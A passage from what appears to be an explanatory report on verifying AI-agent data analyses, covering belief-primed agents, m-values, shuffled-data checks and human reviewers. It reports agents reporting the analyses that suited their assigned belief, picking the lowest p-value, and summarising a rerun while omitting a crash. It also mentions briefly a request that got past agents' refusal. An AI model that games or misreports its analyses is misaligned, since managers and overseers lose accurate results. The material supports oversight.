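The hardest limit is that readers may not recognise a bad prompt. In the Asher experiment, the request that got past the agents' refusal was worded as a matter of reporting uncertainty, and many managers would approve of it. Readers also can't tell from a prompt how much it affected the results. The same request for supporting results greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed Codex's.

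A more informative test is to rerun the analysis with a neutral prompt. If it produces the same figure as "show that the campaign worked", the hint did no harm. If the figures differ, the neutral one is the one to use. The trading-volume experiment cost a few dollars per run, so this test is cheap enough for any decision that matters.

Gunsilius and colleagues have developed a more exact version for statistical tests, in which they keep the prompt and vary the data. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, and it is accurate only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. To check this, they reset the agent and replay it many times on random subsets of the data. They then compare how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable with how often it picks it overall:

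λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable) / (how often it picks it overall)

λ is how many times as often a model picks an analysis when its result is significant as when it is not. If λ is 1, the results did not influence the choice. If it is larger, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet its λ was 2.42. A reported p-value of 0.03 then becomes about 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

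In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The correction takes many repeated runs, and a data team would have to set it up. It also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. If a manager reads the first report, asks the agent to "look again at the loyal customers" and then reports what it finds, replaying the agent can't detect that selection.

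## Placing one reported result among all the defensible ones

Rerunning an analysis with a neutral prompt gives a manager a second figure to compare with the first. A few thousand reruns could show whether the reported figure is typical of what competent analysts would get from the same data or lies at the edge of that range. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) introduces a measure of this, the m-value, and describes an experiment that shows why a reader might need it.

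### One hundred models, one headline

Miao and colleagues picked four questions on which published researchers disagree: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question had one dataset, and the one for immigration covers about 152,000 people in five survey waves between 1985 and 2016.

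For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, for 160 runs in total. The agents were Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6. On immigration, half of them read that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and the other half that they were scientists who wanted the laws relaxed. All of them then read the same instruction to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment". No prompt asked for a particular result.

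Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at all its results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The agents estimated how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Those with the anti-immigration belief tended to report a fall in support, and those with the pro-immigration belief tended to report a rise. The average gap between the two groups was 0.020, or two percentage points of support. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and had a clear view on immigration, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The other three questions showed the same pattern.

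The agents also reported much stronger evidence than people had. The Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The Z-statistics of the two camps of agents differed by 5.7, while those of the two camps of people differed by only 0.6.

Miao and colleagues then reshuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 0.008, two-fifths of its size on the real data.

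### Trying and choosing

Studies of human teams usually record only the final analysis, but the agents logged every model, so Miao and colleagues could see where the belief had its effect.

In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened with each round, because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again at the end, when agents reported models closer to their assigned belief than the average model of their last round. Both the rounds of analysis and the final choice of what to report contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

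In one example from the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration each ran simple regressions and got slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded its estimates as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and then compared each country with itself over time. Many statisticians would recommend that comparison, but the problem is that only the agent whose estimates went against its belief made it.

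The choice of immigration measure mattered most, either the stock (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (arrivals minus departures). The odds of a positive estimate were about a tenth as high with stocks as without, and about five times as high with flows. Pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often than anti-immigration agents did. But the gap between the two groups remained when Miao and colleagues fixed both the immigration measure and the outcome in advance, and also when they used OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code.

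### What the reviewers passed

A second AI system, Codex running on GPT-5.4, reviewed each reported analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160, and the results above cover only those. It passed analyses on the two sides of each question at similar rates.

People with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and 31 of the 40 received a pass from at least two of them.

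The majority vote passed 31 of the 40 analyses, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it looks because the human reviewers hardly agreed about which analyses to pass. On average they passed 69%. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect, which means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree about 57% of the time. A majority vote of three such people would pass 77% of analyses, close to the 78% that the human majority passed. The vote is therefore little help in identifying which analyses were sound. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40.

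Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing answers came from sound analyses. A more cautious reading is that the reviewers had too little information to judge. They saw a summary of the data, controls and method, roughly what a published paper provides, but nothing about the other 99 models. Either way, expert review of the finished analysis was not a dependable way to spot the selection.

### Why belief mattered here and hardly at all before

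In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, and in the later test on this same immigration question, stating a belief had changed little.

Bertran and colleagues had fixed the quantity to estimate, which left fewer choices in the analysis. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in the newer experiment remained under the same restriction.

The requirement to search seems more important. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models with varied outcomes, samples and methods, and then pick one, whereas an agent in the Bertran experiment could stop once it had an analysis it judged reasonable. After the first ten models, the beliefs had made almost no difference, much as in the earlier finding. The experimenters' instructions to search, combined with a belief that gave the search a direction, come close to the confirmation-seeking wordings that Bertran and colleagues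 found so effective.

The beliefs were also stated more strongly than in a passing remark. The pro-immigration agents read that they approached analysis from their own perspective and trusted their own judgment about which findings were credible, and every round began with an instruction to recall that perspective. The experiments also used different language models. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

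A manager could easily combine a stated belief with a request to try many analyses without meaning to. An example is "We think the promotion worked. Try lots of approaches and give me the best one", although neither sentence asks for a favourable answer.

### A disputed yardstick

The 72% depends on a gap between human teams that other researchers dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams whose members had stated, before seeing any data, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The raw differences were small, with average estimates of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. When they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams rose to 0.085 and was significant.

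Breznau's earlier study of the same experiment concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau say that the earlier analysis held constant the methods each team had chosen. Doing so hides any effect that researchers' beliefs had on the results through their choice of method.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) object in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the result depends on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau had coded disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the theory, and the effect is no longer significant when those estimates are included. According to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis, and only the original and two close variants gave a significant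 positive effect. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false, and they stand by their conclusions.

The critics drew up the list of 84 versions themselves, so it isn't a neutral sample either. The gap between the two groups of agents doesn't depend on who is right, because the groups differed only in the belief they received. But the 72% may be a percentage of something close to zero.

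### The m-value

The m-value is the share of defensible analysis paths that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled for a two-sided test. If t is the reported result:

m = 2 × min(share of paths with a result of t or less, share of paths with a result of t or more)

Suppose the fictional retailer ran a promotion in 20 of its 40 shops, and an AI analyst reports that it raised sales by 8%. The analyst could have used other comparison periods, dropped shops that closed for repairs, or counted sales before returns. If there are 1,000 defensible combinations of these choices and 30 of them give an increase of 8% or more, the smaller share is 30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.03. Then m is twice that, 0.06, because very few defensible analyses make the promotion look this good. If 400 of the 1,000 had given 8% or more, m would be 0.8 and the reported increase would be unremarkable.

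Doubling allows for extreme results in either direction and puts the m-value on the same scale as an ordinary two-sided p-value. A p-value accounts for chance variation in the data under a fixed analysis, while an m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. An estimate can therefore have a tiny p-value even if hardly anyone would choose the analysis that produced it.

If analysts chose at random among the defensible paths, one honest result in 20 would have an m-value below 0.05. A single low value is therefore a reason to ask how the analyst arrived at the figure, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately sought it.

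An m-value of 0.06 estimated from 1,000 independent paths has a standard error of about 0.01. Paths from the same agent resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs.

### Sampling the paths with agents

Before AI agents, hardly anyone could calculate such a number, because researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard. Miao and colleagues' solution, Agentic Bootstrap, redraws the analysis many times to see how much a result varies, as the standard bootstrap does with the data.

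For the immigration question, the study used agents with the two opposing beliefs and added 20 agents with no stated belief. The opposing agents were meant to find analysis paths that a neutral one might never try. Sixty agents fitted 100 models each, and 4,392 of the roughly 6,000 models remained after checks and the same AI review as before. At $1.68 per run, the 60 runs cost about $100, which seems to leave out the cost of reviewing the models. The same collection can be used to judge any number of published claims about the question.

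Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative, but the median was close to zero (−0.0017). The central 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same dataset could show either a strongly significant fall in support or a significant rise. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range of 0.040, while the 95% interval for a typical single estimate was only 0.014 wide.

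Miao and colleagues then placed 897 estimates from the 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice among the paths, and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01, compared with an expected 1%. The excess was greatest among significant results. Of the significant human estimates, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant estimates. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

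Selective reporting is only one possible explanation. The 897 estimates come from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess. About a fifth of the human estimates also used a family of statistical models that the agents never tried. The agents' models had gone through a review that repaired faulty standard errors, and the human estimates had not. A team whose standard errors are too small can get an extreme Z-statistic without selecting its results.

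One anti-immigration estimate was −0.35, with an m-value of 0.03. If it is on the same scale as the others, a rise in the immigrant share from 10% to 13% would eliminate all support for welfare. An effect that large would be doubtful even without running 4,392 models.

### What the m-value can miss

An m-value is only as reliable as the set of paths used to calculate it. Suppose 500 of the retailer's 1,000 paths compare this summer with the previous spring, which a careful analyst would reject because sales are seasonal, and five of those 500 give 8% or more. If those 500 paths are removed, 25 of the remaining 500 reach 8%, and m rises from 0.06 to 0.10 even though nothing about the promotion has changed.

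When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the whole collection with Codex, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates. This is good but less reassuring than it sounds, since most estimates were far from the threshold. If each version put m below 0.05 for 13.5% of estimates, about a quarter of the estimates flagged by one would not be flagged by the other.

The agents may also never try some of the choices that matter. Miao and colleagues gave them a list of seven kinds of choice to vary, such as the outcome, the sample and the controls. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) tested how much a fixed list can leave out. Its system reads the code and text of many analyses and builds its list of choices from what the analysts did. The researchers applied it to 204 AI analyses of the football data from the Bertran experiment, and to the code of 19 of the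 original human teams.

The system found 317 points at which the analyses branched. At 17 of these, at least a quarter of the analyses faced the choice and were divided over it. Balaji and colleagues compared their result with the list Bertran and colleagues had drawn up for the same data. Of the most common branching points, 60% had no counterpart on that list, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. Open-ended agents made choices that someone drawing up a list would be unlikely to think of, such as searching for models outside the code they delivered, or switching off all software warnings, which can hide errors.

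Someone reading only the reports would have missed even more. AI reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in the code, and human reports about 53%. An AI analyst asked to list its choices for a business report will therefore give an incomplete list. Comparing the code of several independent runs is a better way to find the rest.

This more thorough approach also has weaknesses. Balaji and colleagues studied only one dataset, and mapping it cost $804, about eight times what Miao and colleagues paid for their agents. Repeated runs of one stage on identical input found between about 281 and 317 branching points, but the common ones were stable. Two complete builds both included all 40 of the points that more than ten analyses had reached.

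One collection of paths can also mix answers to two different questions. The 150 agents asked about trading volume formed two groups, 90 that found growth and 60 that found a fall. A report of no change would match neither group. Yet 40% of the results lie below it and 60% above, so its m-value would be 0.8, which makes it look very typical. A plot of the results would show the two clusters, so nobody should rely on the m-value without one.

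An unusual result may also be the right one. An analyst who left out the outdated football clubs would have been correct even if most others had included them. A mistake that every run shares does not show up in the m-value. If the retailer's returns are missing from the sales table, all 1,000 paths will exclude returns, and an inflated figure will look typical. Researchers who repeated AI analyses of clinical data have seen the same errors from run to run.

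### Running the agent on shuffled data

One kind of shared fault shows up if the agent gets data with a known right answer. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, took 11 datasets with yes-or-no questions and asked Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, to score each answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Codex did this 100 times on the real data and another 100 times on copies in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, so that no columns were related and the answer should have been no.

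In both sets of runs they also made small changes that should not affect a competent analyst:

- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing column names with labels such as "feature1"
- swapping the column names around while leaving the descriptions alone
- telling the agent that the answer was probably yes
- telling the agent that the answer was probably no

Swapped column names would also confuse many human analysts, so a different answer in that case is not a serious concern. Overall, the type of change explained very little of the variation in scores.

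Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. The "Yes check" tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" compares the spread of scores on real and shuffled data. It adds up, over the whole scale, whichever of the two curves is lower:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means that the agent's scores on the real data were completely separate from its scores on noise, and 1 means that they were the same. The researchers set the limit at 0.2. These are five of the 11 results:

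| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
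| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the schools question passed only the Yes check. A manager who ran the agent once could have received a yes on any of the 11 datasets. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship. In some of those runs it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

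Closer answers take more runs to classify. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as the full 100. The mortgage question, with an average barely above 50, took about 100 runs, and the schools question took more than 50 runs.

Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The estimates were not a good substitute for the reruns, because they correlated only weakly with the actual results. The correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

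Shuffling won't reveal an unfair comparison, because it tests whether the agent finds patterns in noise, not whether a real pattern supports the report's interpretation. The retailer's customers who opened its email spent twice as much as those who did not. If the "opened" labels were shuffled, the agent would find no difference, so its conclusion that the email doubled spending would pass the test even though the comparison is unfair.

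Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the columns of interest explained 1% of the variation in the outcome in the comparison data, instead of none. The football and mortgage questions no longer passed, because the agent also said yes to this weak signal. The stricter test suits business decisions, where an effect usually has to be large enough to cover the cost of acting on it. The 1% was an arbitrary choice, and a company would set its own minimum.

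All of these results come from one agent and from published datasets that the model may have seen in training. The 0.2 threshold is also a judgment, and the schools question would have passed at 0.3.

### A small version for a business report

Two hundred runs per question is too many for most companies. For a report that will decide something expensive, a data team could do a smaller version in an afternoon:

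1. Write a neutral, fully defined request, like the one for the email campaign, and leave out the reported figure.
2. Run it five times on each of two companies' models. Keep the runs in separate folders, away from the original report.
3. Use an ordinary script to make a copy of the data with shuffled labels, and run each model on it twice without mentioning the shuffle. For the retailer, the script would shuffle which 20 of the 40 shops had the promotion. A new shuffle for each run is better, because one shuffle might put the best shops together by luck.
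4. List every result beside the reported figure, including the ones that look odd.

At $1.68 to $3 a run, the 14 runs would cost between about $24 and $42. For the retailer's promotion, the results might look like this:

| Source | Estimated effect of the promotion on sales |
|---|---|
| Original report | +8% |
| First model, five runs | +2%, +3%, +3%, +4%, +5% |
| Second model, five runs | +1%, +2%, +4%, +4%, +6% |
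| Shuffled shops, four runs | −2%, −1%, 0%, +1% |

None of the ten new runs reaches 8%, and their median is 3.5%. Most are higher than every result from the shuffled data, so the promotion probably had some effect. If the promotion needs 5% to cover its cost, only two of the ten runs support repeating it. Before dismissing the 8%, somebody should compare the code behind it with the code of the other runs, since the difference may come from a choice that should have been made in those runs too.

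Ten runs are too few for a proper m-value, since the smallest nonzero value they can produce is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. Even if a quarter of all defensible paths gave 8% or more, ten independent runs would all fall below 8% about 6% of the time, and runs of the same model are not fully independent.

The shuffled runs matter most when they show an effect. If they had returned +4% and +6%, the ten figures from the real data would be weak evidence that the promotion worked, even if those ten agreed closely.

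## How 22 analysts checked AI-made analyses

Rerunning an agent shows how much its answers vary, but someone still has to read an analysis to decide whether it is right. Gu and colleagues made the first close study of professionals doing this. They recruited 22 people who analyse data at a large software company, including programme managers, engineers and a finance manager. Thirteen had basic programming skills at most.

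Participants were asked to imagine that an intern had asked an AI assistant a question and wasn't sure whether to believe the answer. The ten answers were real output from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a data-analysis tool from 2023, and eight of them were wrong. The screen showed the AI's explanation and code on the left, and the original data, the table produced by each step, and small charts summarising the columns on the right. Participants couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions.

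One of the ten was the question about returned "items" that misled the fictional Alex, where the AI counted five units instead of two products. Four of the real analysts checked that answer, and only two noticed a problem. A programme manager with ten years' experience looked through the original table, read the explanation and the code, and worked out what the result should be. The manager approved the answer because it matched this expectation, but the expectation rested partly on the AI's account, which already took "items" to mean units.

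### Reading the steps and reading the data

Gu and colleagues saw analysts check the AI's work in two ways. Sometimes they checked what the AI had done by following its steps and comparing the explanation with the code. At other times they checked whether the data made sense by looking through the tables for odd-looking values.

Of the 52 checks in the study, 41 began with the AI's steps. Analysts tended to turn to the data when they noticed a possible issue but were not yet sure of it. They did so in 17 of 31 such cases, and in 13 of those 17 they had been reading the steps until then.

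The order of the checks matters because some errors don't show up in the AI's steps. One question asked for the five top-rated Nivea products. The AI kept only the rows whose brand was "Nivea", as it said it would, but a data scientist who looked at the table found a separate brand called "Nivea Men" that the filter had missed. Another analyst saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films.

Two analysts checked the same wrong answer about flights in different ways. The AI had calculated a city's incoming flights by counting rows of bookings, so it could count one flight many times. A technology strategist thought 2,800 flights was a lot for one day and looked for the reason. A software engineer with 15 years' experience distrusted the result at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that it "looked more or less correct". Three other analysts checked the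 answer, and all of them noticed a problem.

The analysts mostly checked the AI's work the way their jobs had taught them. Software engineers turned to the code, and people used to large spreadsheets or accounts turned to the tables. Not knowing Python, the language of the AI's code, was less of a barrier than one might expect. The strategist had never used it, and on another question translated each step into SQL to see whether it made sense. Knowing what filtering, joining and summing do to a table helped more than knowing Python. Still, several people who couldn't fully follow the code were less sure of their verdicts. Those who began with a plan said they were used to deciding beforehand what could go wrong and what the result should look like.

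We can't estimate a detection rate from the 52 checks. Gu and colleagues picked questions that AI models had got wrong and opened every session with a practice answer that contained an error, so their participants were probably more alert than a manager opening a dashboard. Different people also saw different questions, and nobody checked the same answers without the extra tables, so we can't tell how much the tables helped.

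### How many errors people find

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the least encouraging of the later experiments that reported counts, because its participants were the kind of people most likely to receive these reports. Ten marketing and sales professionals read eight AI-made analyses of a TV company's sales, described in plain language with the code hidden. On every task, Virk and Liu warned them that the AI often makes mistakes and had them restate its method in their own words. They also offered a bonus to the three who did best.

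Everyone missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision, and no flaw was caught by everyone. Many of these flaws could be spotted without statistics. When asked why sales peaked on certain dates, the AI ignored holidays, and most of the marketers didn't object. When asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed.

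A second group of 18 saw the method laid out as separate steps. Eight of nine people noticed the single price when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when each step came with two alternative methods, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On four of the other tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The evidence on alternatives is therefore mixed, and the groups are tiny.

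People who can read the code do better, but perhaps not better than if they had written it themselves. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and could edit its queries. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% of answers right, against 64% for those who wrote their own, a difference that chance could produce about 8% of the time. Excluding one user for whom the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, the figures are 50% and 64%. Newer models would write better queries, so the gap may well have closed.

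The kind of mistake is less likely to be out of date. Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten tool users submitted a query that matched any name containing "Adam". It also counted Douglas Adams and others, and returned 39 instead of 21. Spreadsheet users in *TableTalk* (2025) similarly did little testing of AI-written formulas, in which evaluators later found errors.

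Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested reviewers on a longer document, a paper that an AI research system had written about its own work. The researchers planted errors in the paper so that it misreported the code or the logs. Four reviewers had one hour with the paper and the code. They submitted 21 findings in total, one of which matched a planted error. Another four also had an audit agent, an AI system that could search the full record of the work. They submitted 33 findings, 14 of which matched.

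The trial had only eight people, and the team was testing its own tool. But a further experiment suggests why the agent helped. An AI auditor working alone scored 0.965 out of 1 at picking out falsified claims when it had the full record, but 0.268 when it had only the report. Even a capable person or AI system can't do much to check an analysis from the finished report alone.

All the planted errors were mismatches between the paper and the record, which a tool that compares the two is suited to catch. If an analysis counted five units and the paper reported that accurately, the paper would pass, whether or not five was the right count.

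### More confidence without more accuracy

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better explanations help people catch errors they might miss in raw output. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged answers that an AI agent had found by browsing the web, half of them wrong. They saw the agent's ordinary log of actions for some answers and a display the researchers had designed for others. This display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant step.

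| | Ordinary log | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people rightly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident in these dangerous mistakes with the improved one. The four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. The confidence figures are based on 11 cases per display, so the size of the rise is very uncertain.

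Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement misled the analysts. The ticks appeared even where the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. Earlier in the same project, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

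Findings about web searches may not apply to sales reports, but other studies point the same way. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made readers more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged AI answers using one of three kinds of supporting information. Group accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

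Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded some of their participants thinking aloud. People who said things like "looks good" during a task were not reliably more likely to be right. But tool users answered 31% of tasks correctly when they sounded confused, compared with 67% when they didn't. Only four tool users had usable recordings.

Unfamiliar terms make it easy to accept the AI's wording. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes a company agent that called its delivery forecasts "well-calibrated" when they were consistently off in one direction. The human reviewer didn't know how to interpret the calibration measure and marked the answer as a pass. An automated checker, using written marking rules and a log of the agent's work, flagged this kind of mistake and some faulty queries, and the reviewer changed nine passes to fails.

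At nearly four minutes per answer, checking a dashboard with 12 figures would take about 45 minutes, and people would still miss errors.

### Twenty-seven runs on one eye-disease dataset

A specialist with a trusted analysis to compare against can do much better. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues used public data on 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. A published study had already analysed the data and released its code.

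The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 27 times, in three versions of the product that differ in how independently it works. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it received the study's aims, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a detailed plan. One of these last runs failed completely, leaving 17 written summaries of results.

A clinician found eight of the 17 summaries fully satisfactory. Seven had a minor problem, and two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One described a drug as better at restoring good vision, although the published study had found no such effect. The other reported that eyes with better sight at the start kept good sight for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical without examining it further.

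Good plans did not lead to correct code. The most precise plan called for treating sharpness of vision as a continuous score, but the code split it into categories and crashed. The summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Another of the best plans left the number of injections out of the statistical model, but the code included it. The run with the vaguest plan selected exactly the right eyes. With nine plans this may be partly luck, but managers clearly can't assume an analysis is correct because they approved the AI's plan.

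Most of the serious faults were ones that several runs shared:

| Fault | Runs affected | What comparing the runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| 184 eyes missing from the main group | 7 of the 9 that wrote their own plan | A clear majority for the wrong number |
| An effect too small, because the model included the number of injections | 4 of the 8 finished runs with a supplied plan | Two groups of results, with no sign of which is right |
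| Follow-up periods cut into too many rows | 1 of the same 8 | One odd result |
| No test of the model's assumptions | All 18 that analysed the data | Nothing |

Seven runs, including all six by two of the three versions of Claude, counted 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because they used "more than" where they should have used "at least". An m-value based on those runs would have made the wrong count look perfectly typical. The headline result would not have revealed the error either, because the median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every finished run.

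Including the injections had a larger effect. In the published study, an eye that started with five more letters on the sight chart was about 43% more likely at any moment to reach good vision. The estimate was 22% to 26% in four runs and about 43% in the other four. Repeating the analysis would have revealed the disagreement, but to settle it, somebody had to read the formula in the code and compare it with the plan, which said to leave the injections out and explained why.

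Repeating an analysis does catch faults that occur in only one run. The run with too many rows had 83,088, compared with 35,949 in the reference, and its score for ranking eyes by outcome rose from 0.749 to 0.867 (0.5 is guessing). Anyone who saw only that run might have preferred it, because the fault made the model look better.

The published study had not checked its models' assumptions either. Wu and colleagues tested those models afterwards and found that several important variables broke an assumption of the method. So a trusted reference can share a fault with every AI run, and the fault will go unnoticed unless someone thinks to ask about it. When the researchers told the agent to run such checks, it completed them in 17 of 18 runs.

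These reviewers had unusual advantages. One had six years' experience of clinical data, another had carried out the original analysis, and both knew what the numbers should be. Wu and colleagues write that a "verification time-tax" cancels much of the speed gained. They didn't time the work, so this is a judgement, but it is plausible for line-by-line checking.

### What a non-programmer can inspect

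The marketers in Virk and Liu's study wanted something concrete to look at. One chief marketing officer complained, "There is no data or illustration to back up the results". That's a reasonable demand, and an AI analyst can meet it with very little effort.

The most useful thing to ask for is the table just before the final calculation. For the November returns, it might look like this:

| Order date | Product | Units | Status |
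|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | A | 2 | Returned to seller |
| 19 November | B | 3 | Returned to seller |

The report gives a count of five, but the table has two rows, so a reader can see without Python that the AI counted units. Similarly, anyone reading a list of the 39 authors named "Adam" would have quickly noticed Douglas Adams. If the table is too long to read, the number of rows left after each step and the few largest values are a fair substitute.

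Next, the reader can trace a few records that they already know about. When an error is rare, records at the edge of a rule are much more likely to reveal it than random ones. Ten eyes drawn at random from the 5,978 would include at least one of the missing 184 only about 27% of the time, but an eye that scored exactly the threshold value would have exposed the fault at once. A manager at the fictional retailer could pick an order placed late on 30 September, one that the customer sent back, and one that somebody cancelled, then ask whether each is in the total and for how much. The manager needs to look up the orders in the sales system and decide the right answers before asking. The programme manager who approved the five returned items got their idea of the right answer partly from the AI.

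The reader should also get the definitions in plain words, one per line, since the marketers noticed the untested prices most often when each step was shown separately. Gu and colleagues found that analysts often spotted errors sooner when the AI stated its assumptions. In one task, it wrote that it assumed a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank that year. The column was only a marker, and two analysts caught the mistake by reading that statement. For the returns, the line "counts units, not products" would have been enough.

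A definition may still not match what the code does, just as the eye-disease agent did not follow its own plan. The reader should therefore check each line of the definition against the rows. For example, if the definition excludes cancelled orders, the cancelled order that the manager picked should not appear in the table.

These checks work for counts, totals and averages. They would not have revealed the errors injected into the statistical model, because every row in the table could be correct while the formula was wrong. If a decision depends on such a model, someone who can read the formula has to check it.

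## What an organisation can check without redoing the work

Checks like the ones above happen only if someone is responsible for them, and in many companies nobody is. The British government learned the risk of this in 2012, when errors in a financial model forced it to cancel the award of a large railway contract. The guidance it wrote afterwards also applies well to AI-built dashboards.

### A railway contract and a borrowed model

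On 15 August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that First Group would take over the InterCity West Coast trains between London and Glasgow from Virgin, which had run them since 1997. Virgin went to court. While preparing the department's defence, officials found mistakes in their own calculations, and on 3 October the department cancelled the competition to run the trains.

The mistakes concerned a loan that the department could require a train company's owners to commit, with a larger loan for riskier bids. It guarded against a company winning a contract by promising the government very large payments, taking its profits in the early years and then defaulting. Officials had no tool for calculating the loan's size and no time to build one, so they used a model the department had built to test a different policy, which protected train companies if economic growth differed from the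 forecast. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) found that nobody gave the model any extra checks when its purpose changed.

The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as if they already included inflation and calculated a loan of £252 million for First Group. With inflation included, the loan would have been about £355 million. That is 41% more, roughly what 12 years of 3% inflation would add. The model ran normally and £252 million looked reasonable, so nothing signalled the error.

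Officials also used two different figures for how strongly rail demand responds to economic growth. The figure in the model was 1.4, meaning that demand rises by about 1.4% when the economy grows by 1%, but officials used 1.8 when they adjusted the bids for risk. According to the National Audit Office, using 1.8 throughout and correcting for inflation would have raised one bidder's loan by more than 250%.

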